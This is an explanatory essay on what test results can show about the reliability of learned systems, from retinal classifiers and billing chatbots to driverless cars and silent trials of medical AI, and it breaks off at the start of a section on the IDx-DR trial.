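# Trusting learned systems because they passed tests: what testing in real use can show for narrow classifiers and for generative models

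## What it means to trust a system because it passed tests

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. For conventional programs, test results are one source of evidence among several. Engineers can also read the code, review the design and sometimes prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, the written statement of which outputs it may give for which inputs. They lack most of this other evidence for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by people. A learned system is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of numerical settings that an automatic procedure adjusts until the outputs match a large stock of examples.

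Suppose a tool reads photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and gives one of two outputs: "refer", meaning that the patient should see an eye specialist, or "do not refer". (The tool and the figures given for it below are invented.) If a programmer had written the tool by hand, its code would contain a rule about, for example, the number and size of dark red spots, and a reviewer could ask a specialist whether the rule was sound. But the tool is a trained network that contains no such rule, so its developers could print every number in it and still have nothing that a specialist could assess.

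Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, concludes that engineers can at present validate neural networks only empirically, as black boxes, by observing their inputs and outputs. A finite run of successes therefore cannot establish a claim such as "this tool never misses a detached retina", though a single counterexample would refute it. Trying every input is feasible only for very simple devices such as small logic circuits. In an earlier paper, *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini note that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove a program free of faults, and that testers are often arbitrary in how they infer future reliability from a series of passes.

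Researchers are also trying to look inside networks and explain their outputs. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this work is young and that the leading explanation techniques can be wrong or disagree with one another, so anyone who relies on one also has to show that it is reliable. Most of the evidence for trusting a network therefore comes from comparing its outputs with right answers, though philosophers dispute whether a good track record is enough by itself.

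### Where the test cases come from

Developers usually begin with a held-out test set. They collect examples with known answers, perhaps 50,000 retinal photographs labelled by specialists, set some aside and train on the rest. They split the data because a network can match its training examples closely and still be useless on new ones. Grote and colleagues note that a deep network trained on white noise will fit the training sample very well and then fail on all new data. If the held-out photographs are a random sample from some population, and nobody used them to choose the system, the success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on other photographs from that population.

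Both conditions are easy to break. If a team tries twenty versions on the test set and keeps the best, the winning score will tend to overstate how well that version performs. Strictly, a test set is good for only one use. The estimate also applies only to the population that supplied the photographs. If they all came from two university hospitals, the estimate is not guaranteed to hold at a high-street optician.

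A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure that anyone can run on any system. It lets people compare systems, which a private test set does not. But its compilers did not choose the tasks for a particular clinic, and published tasks can end up in training data. Grote and colleagues ask whether it is possible to test models trained on much of the internet on unseen data.

In-situ testing means testing a system in the setting where it will be used, on the cases it will handle and with the people who will work with it. For the retinal tool, that means this clinic's camera and patients, the technician who takes the pictures on a busy morning, and the nurse who acts on the output. It costs more than the other two and comes later, but the test conditions are much closer to those of actual use, so the tester has to assume less when predicting how the system will perform.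 Next year's patients may still differ from this year's.

### Four terms, and what happens to them when the task widens

The operational profile lists the kinds of cases that occur in use and how often each occurs. For example, two clinics that see the same three kinds of photographs in different proportions have different operational profiles.

| Kind of photograph | Share of cases at clinic A | Share of cases at clinic B | How often the tool is wrong |
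|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, healthy eye | 80% | 60% | 1% |
| Sharp, diseased eye | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Blurred | 5% | 25% | 20% |

The oracle is the procedure that decides whether an output was right, here a panel of specialists who examine the patient. The panel can pass a wrong output or fail a right one, and these errors affect the count of failures but can't be detected from it.

The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on the next case drawn from the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it, for the simplest setting, as a sum over all possible cases *x*:

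failure probability = Σ *O*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)

*P*(*x*) is how often case *x* occurs, and *O*(*x*) is 1 if the oracle marks the output as a failure and 0 if not. With the cases grouped as in the table, clinic A's failure rate is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.024, or 2.4%. The same sum for clinic B gives 6.2%. Both clinics use the same tool and oracle, but clinic B has failures more than twice as often as clinic A. Zhao reports a similar effect with real test scores. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its inferred reliability changed with the assumed mix of the two.

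A fixed program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur, but Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, explains that we can still speak of the chance of failure because it is uncertain when those circumstances will arise. Testers therefore don't need to try every possible photograph. They draw cases at random from the profile and count the failures. The precision of the result depends on how many cases they draw (the arithmetic is in the next section), not on how many photographs could exist.

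Coverage is how much of future use the tests represent, measured by type of case or by share of use. If the testers at clinic A throw out the blurred photographs, their tests cover two of the three types of case and 95% of use. The failure probability could then be anywhere from 1.4%, if the tool is always right on blurred photographs, to 6.4%, if it is always wrong on them. At clinic B, the same omission leaves a range of 1.2% to 26.2%.

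If clinic A uses a language model to write the clinic letter, the account of the visit that goes to the patient's family doctor, the failure probability is still the chance that the next letter is a failure. But the oracle is harder to define. The retinal tool had one right output and one wrong one, whereas a letter can be good in many ways, and its faults can range in severity from a clumsy sentence to a missing follow-up date to the wrong eye. Someone has to decide in advance which faults count as failures, and two experienced doctors may mark the same letter differently.

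The operational profile is also harder to define, because each case now includes the patient's history, earlier correspondence and the doctor's instruction, including its wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which Sclar and colleagues changed the format of a prompt without changing its meaning, and the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by as much as 76 percentage points. That figure is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such formats occur in practice. But "routine follow-up letter" may be too coarse a label for a type of case. Coverage is then harder to measure, because it is the share of case types that have been tested, and the clinic cannot list them all.

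Sifakis judged in 2023 that rigorous testing of large language models seemed almost impossible, because nobody could specify which responses to a prompt are acceptable and nobody had criteria for how well a set of tests covers natural language. Zhao holds that the concepts of testing still apply but the modelling becomes much harder. Zhao's view looks better for the clinic letter, at least in part, because a clinic can declare that naming the wrong eye or the wrong drug is a failure, and a reader with the patient's record can check for it. Sifakis's objection still applies to judging whether the letter is clear, tactful and complete enough.

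### Looking for faults and estimating how often failures occur

Testing can serve two different aims, though it can look the same under both. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects where they seem likely, so that someone can remove them. In operational testing, the tester wants to learn how reliable the software is, and so feeds it the mix of inputs expected in use and waits for failures. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the manoeuvres the pupil does badly, and operational testing to a driving examination.

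A debug tester of the retinal tool would collect blurred pictures, rare diseases and eyes with old surgical scars. If she settles for equal numbers of the three kinds in the table, the tool fails on 8.3% of her suite, which is not the failure probability at either clinic. She could raise that figure by adding more blurred pictures, without any change to the tool or the patients, because it depends on the mix she chose.

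If she knows how common each kind of photograph is in use and picked her examples at random within each kind, she can weight the three results by each kind's share at clinic A and recover the 2.4% figure. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of photograph she never tested, and it gives the wrong figure if she chose the hardest blurred pictures she could find.

Passing a hard test suite also does not show that a system's failure rate is low. When a person succeeds at hard cases, we can often infer that they will succeed at easy ones, since a surgeon who can perform a difficult operation can usually perform a routine one. This inference is less reliable for neural networks. Sifakis points to adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network gets wrong even though they have been altered so slightly that a person cannot tell them from the originals. A case that looks easy to the person assembling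 the tests may therefore be hard for the network.

A study of nine large IBM software products, published by E. N. Adams in 1984, is the classic evidence that the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. According to Zhao, about a third of the observed faults were triggered so rarely that each caused a failure, on average, roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao illustrates the effect by assuming that the failure rates of individual faults add. Removing 100 such faults then lowers the failure rate by 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 1/5 = 0.2 a year, ten times as much. Littlewood instead puts the share of 5,000-year faults at more than 60%, but the conclusion holds on either figure. Littlewood adds that the systems contained many thousands of these faults and were still acceptably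 reliable.

Fenton and Neil (1999) report in *Software metrics* that, in two releases of a major commercial system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost none in operation. Anyone who had used the number of faults found in testing to predict which modules would show the most in operation would have picked the wrong ones. Fenton and Neil suspect that those modules had been tested most thoroughly, but they lacked the data on testing effort to confirm it, and they do not claim that the pattern is general.

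The word "fault" is hard to apply to learned systems, and Frankl and colleagues found it hard to define even for ordinary programs, because programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and many different changes would work. They prefer to speak of a failure region, a set of inputs on which the program fails and which some change corrects. For the retinal tool, this could be a group of photographs, perhaps of eyes clouded by cataract, that it gets wrong until the developers retrain it, since there is no wrong line of code to fix. Frankl and colleagues assume in their model that a fix introduces no new failures, but concede that this is not always true. The assumption is less safe for the retinal tool because retraining can change settings throughout the network, so developers cannot simply apply the old version's test results to the new one.

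Debug testing can still be worthwhile. When Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches by how reliable the software was after repair, they found special cases in which each did better. Operational testing tends to find the most common failures first, while a debug tester may spend weeks on failures that rarely occur. But their reliability measure treats all failures as equally serious. A clinic worried about missing a rare disease that causes blindness has good reason to test for it specifically, even if missing it adds little to the average failure rate.

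### From a benchmark score to a reliability claim

A score of 94% on the retinal benchmark describes how the tool performed on selected tasks under a particular scoring procedure. It is useful for comparing tools and noticing when a new version is worse. A reliability claim is about future use and must specify more. A claim for clinic A might be, "With this camera and version 3.2 of the tool, the failure probability per photograph is below 3%, as judged by the specialist panel, at 95% confidence, until the camera or the software changes." If any of these details is missing, the clinic can't tell exactly what the claim covers or how long it applies.

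The phrase about confidence is needed because a test gives only an estimate. Zhao gives the example of an imaginary customer-support service that answers billing disputes. The company will accept it only if the upper bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The upper bound is the highest failure probability still compatible with the test results at the stated confidence, here 95%. Suppose the tests give an estimate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below 2.5%, but the upper bound is not, so the evidence does not support acceptance. The company cannot yet rule out a failure probability above 2.5%, though the tests don't establish one either.

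A benchmark can contribute to such a claim if someone shows that its tasks resemble a fair sample of the clinic's cases, or reweights them until they do, and also shows that its scoring matches what the clinic regards as failure. Zhao holds that this connection needs its own argument, and that calling a test a benchmark neither establishes the connection nor rules it out.

A reliability claim is also narrower than a claim of safety or security. A system is reliable if it does what is required under stated conditions, safe if it avoids intolerable harm, and secure if it withstands deliberate attack. A tool that sends many healthy patients to a specialist may be unreliable without being dangerous. And a system with a low average failure probability may still fail often under attack, because an attacker chooses the inputs and has no reason to follow the operational profile.

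## How many test cases a reliability claim needs

The number of test cases needed depends on the claim they have to support, so a company must define the claim before it starts counting. Zhao's imaginary billing service, for example, has a 2.5% limit on serious failures per conversation. A conversation begins when a customer raises a new billing dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a transfer to a human, the customer giving up, or a preset limit on the exchange. Serious failures include materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosure of private account details, and telling the customer that a dispute is resolved when it is not. The company must also specify which customers the claim covers and which version of the service, meaning the language model, its standing instructions, the documents it can retrieve, its filters and its permissions.

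The unit of use can matter as much as the threshold. If the company had written "2.5% per reply", a service that only just met the claim could fail in 18% of eight-reply conversations, assuming replies fail independently (1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 0.18).

### The bound when no case fails

Suppose the company draws *n* conversations at random from the operational profile and none of them fails. If the failure probability is *p*, one conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

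(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a bound of 2.5% it gives 120 conversations, and the exact equation gives 119.

The equation does not include the number of possible inputs. Customers could word their disputes in endless ways, and 119 conversations would still be enough, provided the company drew them at random from the disputes it will face. A retinal tool with two outputs would also need 119 cases for the same bound.

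The 95% describes the test procedure. If the company applied this test to many services that each failed in 2.5% of conversations or more, at most 5% of them would pass. The test alone can't show that this particular service has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 2.5%. For that, the company would also need an estimate, made before the test, of the failure rates such services tend to have.

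### The cost of allowing failures

A test that tolerates no failures will reject many good systems. A service with a true failure probability of 1% is well within the 2.5% limit, yet it has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a failure. Testers can instead plan a longer test that allows for one. The equation then gains a second term, because the single failure could fall on any of the *n* cases:

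(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Upper bound to be shown | Cases needed if none fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion | about 6.3 billion |

Good systems are more likely to pass the longer tests. The service that fails in 1% of conversations has a 44% chance of passing the 188-case test and a 54% chance of passing the 250-case test.

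Testers have to choose how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 299 cases to show that the failure probability is below 1%, see one failure, and decide to run another 174 to bring the total to 473. The result looks like the one-failure entry in the table, but a system with a failure probability of exactly 1% could now pass in two ways. It could have no failures in the first 299 cases (a 5.0% chance), or one failure there and none in the next 174 (2.6%). Its chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, so the confidence is about 92% instead of 95%.

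A system with a failure rate close to the threshold needs a much longer test. Twelve failures in 670 conversations would give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, the figures in Zhao's example of a rejected service. If failures continued at the same rate, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

### Counting cases for a classifier's sensitivity

The retinal tool can miss a diseased eye or refer a healthy one. When the disease is rare, a single overall failure probability is a poor measure of how often the tool misses diseased eyes. Clinics therefore ask about sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the tool correctly refers, which can be estimated only from diseased cases.

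Suppose the sensitivity is near 90% and the clinic wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points either way. With the usual approximation for a two-sided 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, the number of diseased cases is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 139

If 1% of patients have the disease and the clinic recruits every patient, it needs about 13,900 people to expect 139 with the disease. The other 13,761 add nothing to the estimate of sensitivity, but they are useful for measuring false alarms. If the tool wrongly refers 10% of healthy people, a sample of that size is enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point.

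If the clinic only needs to show that sensitivity is above some minimum, it can apply the zero-failure equation to misses. Twenty-nine diseased cases without a miss support a claim that sensitivity is above 90%. A claim that it is above 99% requires 299 diseased cases without a miss, which means testing about 29,900 people at the same prevalence. If the clinic wants a separate estimate for each of three cameras, it needs 139 diseased cases per camera.

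A study could reach these numbers sooner by enrolling patients whom a hospital has already diagnosed. But their disease may be more advanced and easier to see, which is one reason clinical trials of such tools (the subject of the next section) recruit ordinary patients despite the cost.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these figures assume that the cases are independent and come from the right operational profile, that the oracle is accurate, and that the system does not change. Running more cases does not make any of these assumptions true. For example, if the oracle misses half of all serious failures, 119 conversations with no detected failures give an upper bound of 2.5% on the rate of detected serious failures, but 5% on the rate of all serious failures.

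Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose one error in the billing system affects many customers, who all contact the service in the same week. Their conversations will tend to pass or fail together, so ten of them tell the company less than ten unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 120 conversations in clusters of ten, with *ρ* at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 32. If all 120 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9%. The company would need about 440 conversations to get the same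 bound as from 119 independent ones.

The formula was made for averages and is only a rough guide when there are no failures. A run without failures also provides no data for estimating *ρ*, so the company has to take a value from earlier tests or choose a cautious one. Zhao recommends recording which conversations share a customer, an incident, a set of retrieved documents or the same serving conditions, so that the analysis can at least account for the clusters.

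The assumption that the system stays the same no longer holds once developers fix a fault found in testing. Reliability growth models let them keep using the evidence gathered before the repair. These models fit a curve to the times between successive failures as developers repair the software, then extend it to predict later failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Running time had grown almost twelvefold but the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later repairs improve reliability less.

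The curve is also valid only if the last repair made nothing worse, which can't be determined from the earlier failures. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free cases since the repair. Under this rule, developers who have just retrained a billing service's model would have to start the 119 conversations again.

### Why seldom-used systems are easier to test

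A reactor protection system acts only on demand, when something goes wrong and the nuclear reactor must be shut down. Littlewood calculates that to be 99% confident that the probability of failure per demand is below one in 1,000, engineers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Engineers can simulate that many demands, and they ran a test of this kind on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand would mean an average of one failure every 10,000 years.

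A flight-control computer has to act many times a second, so each action must be far more reliable to achieve the same safety over a year or a flight. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. At ten inputs a second, the mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the failure probability per input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that only just met the requirement would process an average of 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs before it failed. Testing that many inputs at a tenth of a second each would take 1.14 million years.

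Butler and Finelli then kept the requirement and the time per test the same and reduced the number of inputs the system receives in use:

| Inputs in use | Average testing time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |

A few hours of testing can cover centuries of use for a system that receives one input a day. But these times are averages for seeing one failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take a failure-free run about three times as long, which is roughly 3.4 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and four years for one that receives one a day.

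Running copies in parallel helps, but with 10,000 copies of the fast system the average wait is still 114 years. Butler and Finelli also consider the figures for slow systems optimistic. Slow systems usually need more than a tenth of a second per input, and a person or program has to check whether each output was right.

In tests of a language model that writes clinic letters, checking the letters is likely to take most of the time. A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate requires about 3,000 letters without a failure. A computer could produce them in an afternoon, but a doctor who takes five minutes to check each one against the patient's record would need 250 hours.

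### What earlier evidence can add

People who assess a system usually know something about it before testing, such as how its developers worked or how an earlier version performed. Bayesian methods let them include this knowledge. The assessor writes down a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible failure probability is before the test, and then updates it using the test results.

A prior that expresses no knowledge barely reduces the number of test cases needed. If the company treats every failure probability for the billing service as equally plausible before testing, it needs 118 clean conversations for the 2.5% bound instead of 119. But it can now say that, given that prior, there is a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 2.5%.

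According to Littlewood, he and Strigini showed in 1993 that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours without failure. This follows if we treat all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. The chance of running for a further *t* hours without failure is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. After a year without failure, the chance of another nine years without failure is one in ten.

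A more informative prior can substantially reduce the testing needed. If the company judges that an earlier version's record is equivalent to 60 clean conversations with the new version, it needs only 58 more. But nobody tested the new version in those 60 conversations, so the bound is only as sound as the judgement that the two versions behave alike. At the extreme reliability levels that aircraft need, the bound depends almost entirely on the prior. A million clean tests are about 0.03% of the 3 billion needed for a bound of one in a billion, so an assessor who claims that bound after a million tests is relying mostly on what he believed before testing.

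It is also hard to say how much other evidence should count. Littlewood finds surprisingly little data on how reliable software is when developers follow a particular process, and any such data would describe the average project. At Sizewell B, the experts agreed that the combined evidence from the production process, testing and code analysis supported a failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand. The original requirement was one in 10,000, but the weaker claim proved sufficient after engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant.

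The design of a system can sometimes strengthen a reliability claim more than a favourable prior can. Littlewood describes a complex primary protection system with a much simpler backup. Suppose the primary fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is one chance in 100 that the backup has any flaw. Assume, as the worst case, that a flawed backup fails whenever the primary does. If the primary's failures are independent of whether the backup is flawed, the chance that both fail on a demand is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Testing could support the 1/10,000 figure, and a formal proof might support the 1/100 figure because the backup is so simple.

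The same multiplication does not work for two complex programs that do the same job, because experiments have found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. A learned system could be the primary in Littlewood's arrangement, but it would make a poor backup. Nobody can inspect a large network and give good reasons to believe it has no faults.

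### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a middle case. They face as wide a range of situations as any letter-writing model, but a collision is much easier to recognise than a bad letter, and a large fleet builds up driving data quickly.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure equation to miles of driving. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

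Measuring the rate is harder than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die, if the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to bound their rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the effect on deaths by test driving before release. RAND's related article *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that accurate measurement might be impossible until a great many such cars were on the roads.

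Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Three months earlier, the total was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The company compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Statistically significant? |
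|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | Yes |
| Any injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | Yes |
| Any injury, front to rear | 169 | 88 | Yes |
| Any injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed, head-on | 13 | 9 | No |
| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | No |
| Death, counted separately | not given | not given | Too few miles to test |

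(The first row follows from Waymo's report of 55 fewer such crashes, a reduction of 95%.)

Chance is a very poor explanation for Waymo's lower rates of injury and serious-injury crashes relative to its benchmark. The evidence is weaker for head-on and secondary crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. The figures also exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and snow, which is rare in these cities.

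Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question of deaths. Their figure requires that no deaths occur over those miles, and Waymo's page does not give a separate count of fatal crashes. The 275 million figure is also based on a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's cars drive on city streets. Finally, Waymo's miles come from many versions of the software. Pooling them is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect so far, but it gives less assurance about the current version.

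Most of the dispute is about the human crash rate used for comparison. Police records miss many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Without the correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

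The choice of drivers is a bigger problem. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It therefore measures the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo, which is useful for a city deciding whether to admit the service. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison, but Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to make it properly. In an insurance study that Swiss Re led with Waymo's collaboration, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in recent-model cars, which suggests that old cars explain little of the gap.

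Waymo does most of these analyses itself, though it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made an independent comparison over about 50 million Waymo miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also called for better data collection. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims because reporting is inconsistent.

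Commentators disagree about what this record shows. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says that we do not know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile at about a tenth of the human rate, though one person interviewed there agrees that the analysis would be more credible if it did not come from Waymo. The evidence favours the second view for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. The IIHS result also supports this view, and the known problems with the benchmark do not easily explain such a large gap.

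For deaths, Zipper's answer is still right. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected that nobody yet knew whether the cars were saving lives, and estimated that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and its fleet has since grown so much that his estimate is now too long. At the present rate of more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But to support a claim about one version of the software, it would have to leave that version unchanged for the whole period and have no deaths in crashes involving its cars.

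## Testing a medical image classifier, from stored images to the clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. Several companies sell classifiers that detect it in photographs of the eye. Developers can test such a classifier on stored images, on images from other hospitals, on current patients without using its output in their care, and then in a trial where the output does affect care. They can also monitor it after release. The later tests cost more and take longer, but they catch errors that tests on stored images can't.

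### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Testers report a classifier's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags. Because sensitivity does not measure false alarms, they also report specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. A patient who has just been flagged needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and one who has been cleared needs the negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared patients who do not have it.

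Realistic numbers come from southern India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has screened more than 600,000 patients with ARDA, a tool from Google and its sister company Verily. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, compared a random sample of its results with specialists' grades. Among the photographs clear enough to grade, 3.7% showed severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. For these stages the tool had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. In a group of 10,000 patients, that would mean:

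| | Advanced disease | No advanced disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 359 | 347 | 706 |
| Tool clears | 11 | 9,283 | 9,294 |
| Total | 370 | 9,630 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 359/706, or about 51%, and the negative predictive value is 9,283/9,294, or 99.9%. Patients without advanced disease outnumber those with it by 26 to 1, so even though the tool clears 96% of them, they make up nearly half of those it flags.

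At a clinic where 1% of patients have advanced disease, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of 21%, compared with 87% where 20% of patients have it. A hospital therefore can't take predictive values from a study in which the disease was more or less common. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but they also depend on how advanced the patients' disease is, since early disease is harder to see.

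Developers can also trade sensitivity against specificity. The network produces a score, and the tool flags every patient whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. ARDA's threshold favours sensitivity, which makes sense when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist and a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight.

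### Stored images

Testing on held-out images is the easiest test to run because the photographs, and often the labels, already exist. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, ran one tool on 850,908 photographs from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 clinics. A test of this size gives precise estimates, even for fairly small groups of patients. Using consecutive visits also prevents anyone from picking only the clearest images. Testing on held-out images will expose a network that has done little more than memorise its training images.

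An archive contains only the photographs that somebody managed to take and keep. Specialists often label the disease from the same photographs that the tool is tested on. If a photograph does not show the disease, both the specialist and the tool can miss it, and the test will count their agreement as a success.

Images from other hospitals add new cameras, patients and labelling habits. They can reveal that a network relies on some peculiarity of the hospital that supplied its training data (see the next section). Developers have to negotiate access to these images and often pay for new labels. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a severe test of this kind, with newly taken pictures. Researchers in Singapore had developed the tool on hospital photographs of eyes with dilated pupils. Field workers in India then went from house to house and photographed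 the eyes of 11,199 people with a handheld camera, without dilating their pupils. The tool flagged 63% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed it. The camera, the operators, the pupil dilation and the population had all changed, so these figures do not show which change reduced accuracy most.

### Silent running on live patients

In a silent trial, the model runs on patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model tested there reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery.

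The researchers measured the model's performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to one that did not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. It flagged all 523 as needing surgery, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

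The main cause of the low score was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the score rose to 0.85. The team had also suspected other causes. The new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51.

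By then the researchers had used the silent trial to repair the model, so that trial could no longer provide an independent estimate of the model's performance. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. The score was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

Testing on Kwong and colleagues' original archive could not have revealed the problem, because all its files were in the old format. A silent trial catches such faults in the path from the scanner to the model before they can harm anyone. It takes months, and staff must spend time recording predictions that help no patient. It also keeps the predictions from influencing the oracle, which in Toronto was whether the child eventually had surgery. If the surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have followed some of them, making the model look more accurate than it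 was.

British hospitals have used the same method. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a National Health Service (NHS) trust hid a chest X-ray tool's output from its doctors, then used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety case. Practice still varies widely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of evidence on medical AI after development, cites a 2026 survey by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent reporting and no formal guidance for silent trials. Even a well-run silent trial does not show how staff will respond to the output.

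### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the image. It uses two photographs of each eye and gives one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or insufficient image quality.

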